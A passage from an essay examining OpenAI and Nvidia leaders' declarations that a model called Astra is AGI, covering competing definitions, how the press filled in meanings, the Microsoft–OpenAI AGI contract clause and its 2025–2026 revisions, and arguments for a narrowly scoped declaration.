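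Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it criticises Marcus for using the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage even though Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*. It argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

That criticism is partly right. Most well-educated adults will never make a Nobel-level discovery or write an Oscar-winning screenplay, so a system could match them and still fail several of the tasks. Even if eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, a system with fewer could still be general. *A Definition of AGI* would therefore be a fairer test of Huang's claim. But Marcus's main complaint doesn't depend on the choice of test, since it was up to Huang to say what he meant.

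### What listeners may infer

Because Brockman and Huang did not define AGI, journalists supplied definitions. Fast Company Middle East put the charter's definition right after Brockman's closing line. The Next Web said OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The Tribune described AI that can match or surpass people at any intellectual task. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, though she added that researchers dispute the definition.

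A reader of one article could conclude that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, and a reader of another that it can do any intellectual task, though Brockman had claimed neither. Because he left readers to judge for themselves, his statement is almost impossible to disprove and very easy to misunderstand.

Other readers may infer even more from an AGI declaration. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Siegler worries that a declaration makes it seem the whole world will change overnight. He jokes that AGI is supposedly here, yet his computer still can't get his mother home from the airport.

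His joke shows how easily people connect AGI with useful help in the physical world. Astra completed only 19.0% of tasks on RobotWorld, the broad robot simulation. Even if Astra met every cognitive definition in the table, someone who took "AGI" to include housework would badly overestimate what it can do.

These examples show how a declaration could mislead people, but not how many it misled. To find out, researchers could survey two groups, showing one Brockman's closing line and the other a list of Astra's scores, then asking both whether Astra could cook a meal, run a three-week project alone or do most office jobs. If the first group overestimated Astra much more often, that would be good evidence that the wording was misleading.

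### What a declaration could trigger

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". For several years, Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's later models if OpenAI declared AGI, though it could have kept the existing ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Under the original clause, OpenAI's board alone could make that declaration. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

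The AGI clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, so they needed a more measurable definition than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a press report that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This was easier to check than human-level intelligence, but a system can be profitable without being general, or the reverse.

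In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI. But its exclusive rights would end with AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

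Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads this as removing the condition that payments would stop at AGI, and Willison also concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

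A formal declaration in December 2025 would therefore have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if the panel had agreed. Brockman's words in September 2026 had no such effect. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new agreement and his welcome to the AGI era, and suggests that money explains the change in how OpenAI uses the word, but the timing doesn't prove that. The new terms made it easier for OpenAI to talk about AGI, but they also removed its financial reason to declare it, since a declaration would no longer release OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft. They also appear to have removed the panel's role, so OpenAI no longer has to convince outside experts before it uses the word.

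### The case for a narrow declaration

Some people think the term "AGI" is accurate even though Astra has obvious weaknesses. Forrester argues that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level, and that critics keep moving the requirements towards something much harder. Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from skill. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

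By that definition, Brockman and Huang were years late rather than premature. Their announcements would also have been much less newsworthy, because the definition gives no reason to single out Astra. Astra differs from earlier systems in how well it performs, so anyone who uses this definition to defend the declaration still needs to say what level of performance Astra has reached.

Other AGI pioneers set a higher standard. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Neither objection involves robots, so someone could accept a purely cognitive definition and still reject the declarations.

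The practical defence of declaring AGI now is that waiting for agreement, or for robots that can cook, could delay preparation for what AI can already do. Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that a system can make schools' assumptions obsolete without satisfying every definition of AGI. If Astra can complete an essay or a spreadsheet assignment by operating a pupil's computer, a school has to reconsider its homework now. Brockman likewise used his remark to Stratechery to argue that safety needed as much attention as capability.

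A school can rethink its homework whether or not Astra is called AGI. Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI" and says that calling it AGI goes beyond the public evidence.

Repeated AGI declarations may lose the public's attention, though defenders can fairly reply that a famous term reaches people who would never read a table of scores. TechRadar responded to Huang's second declaration with the question "The CEO who cried AGI?", and people who see little change after each announcement may ignore a later one that matters more.

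A narrow declaration could avoid much of this problem by stating its scope in the same sentence as the term "AGI". OpenAI could have called Astra an AGI for computer tasks, citing its success rate on tasks that take about 40 minutes, and said whether it had tried the model on projects lasting weeks. It could have added that Astra fails about four in five tasks in a broad robot simulation. Critics might still have rejected the label, but teachers would have known to rethink homework and care homes not to expect robot nurses.
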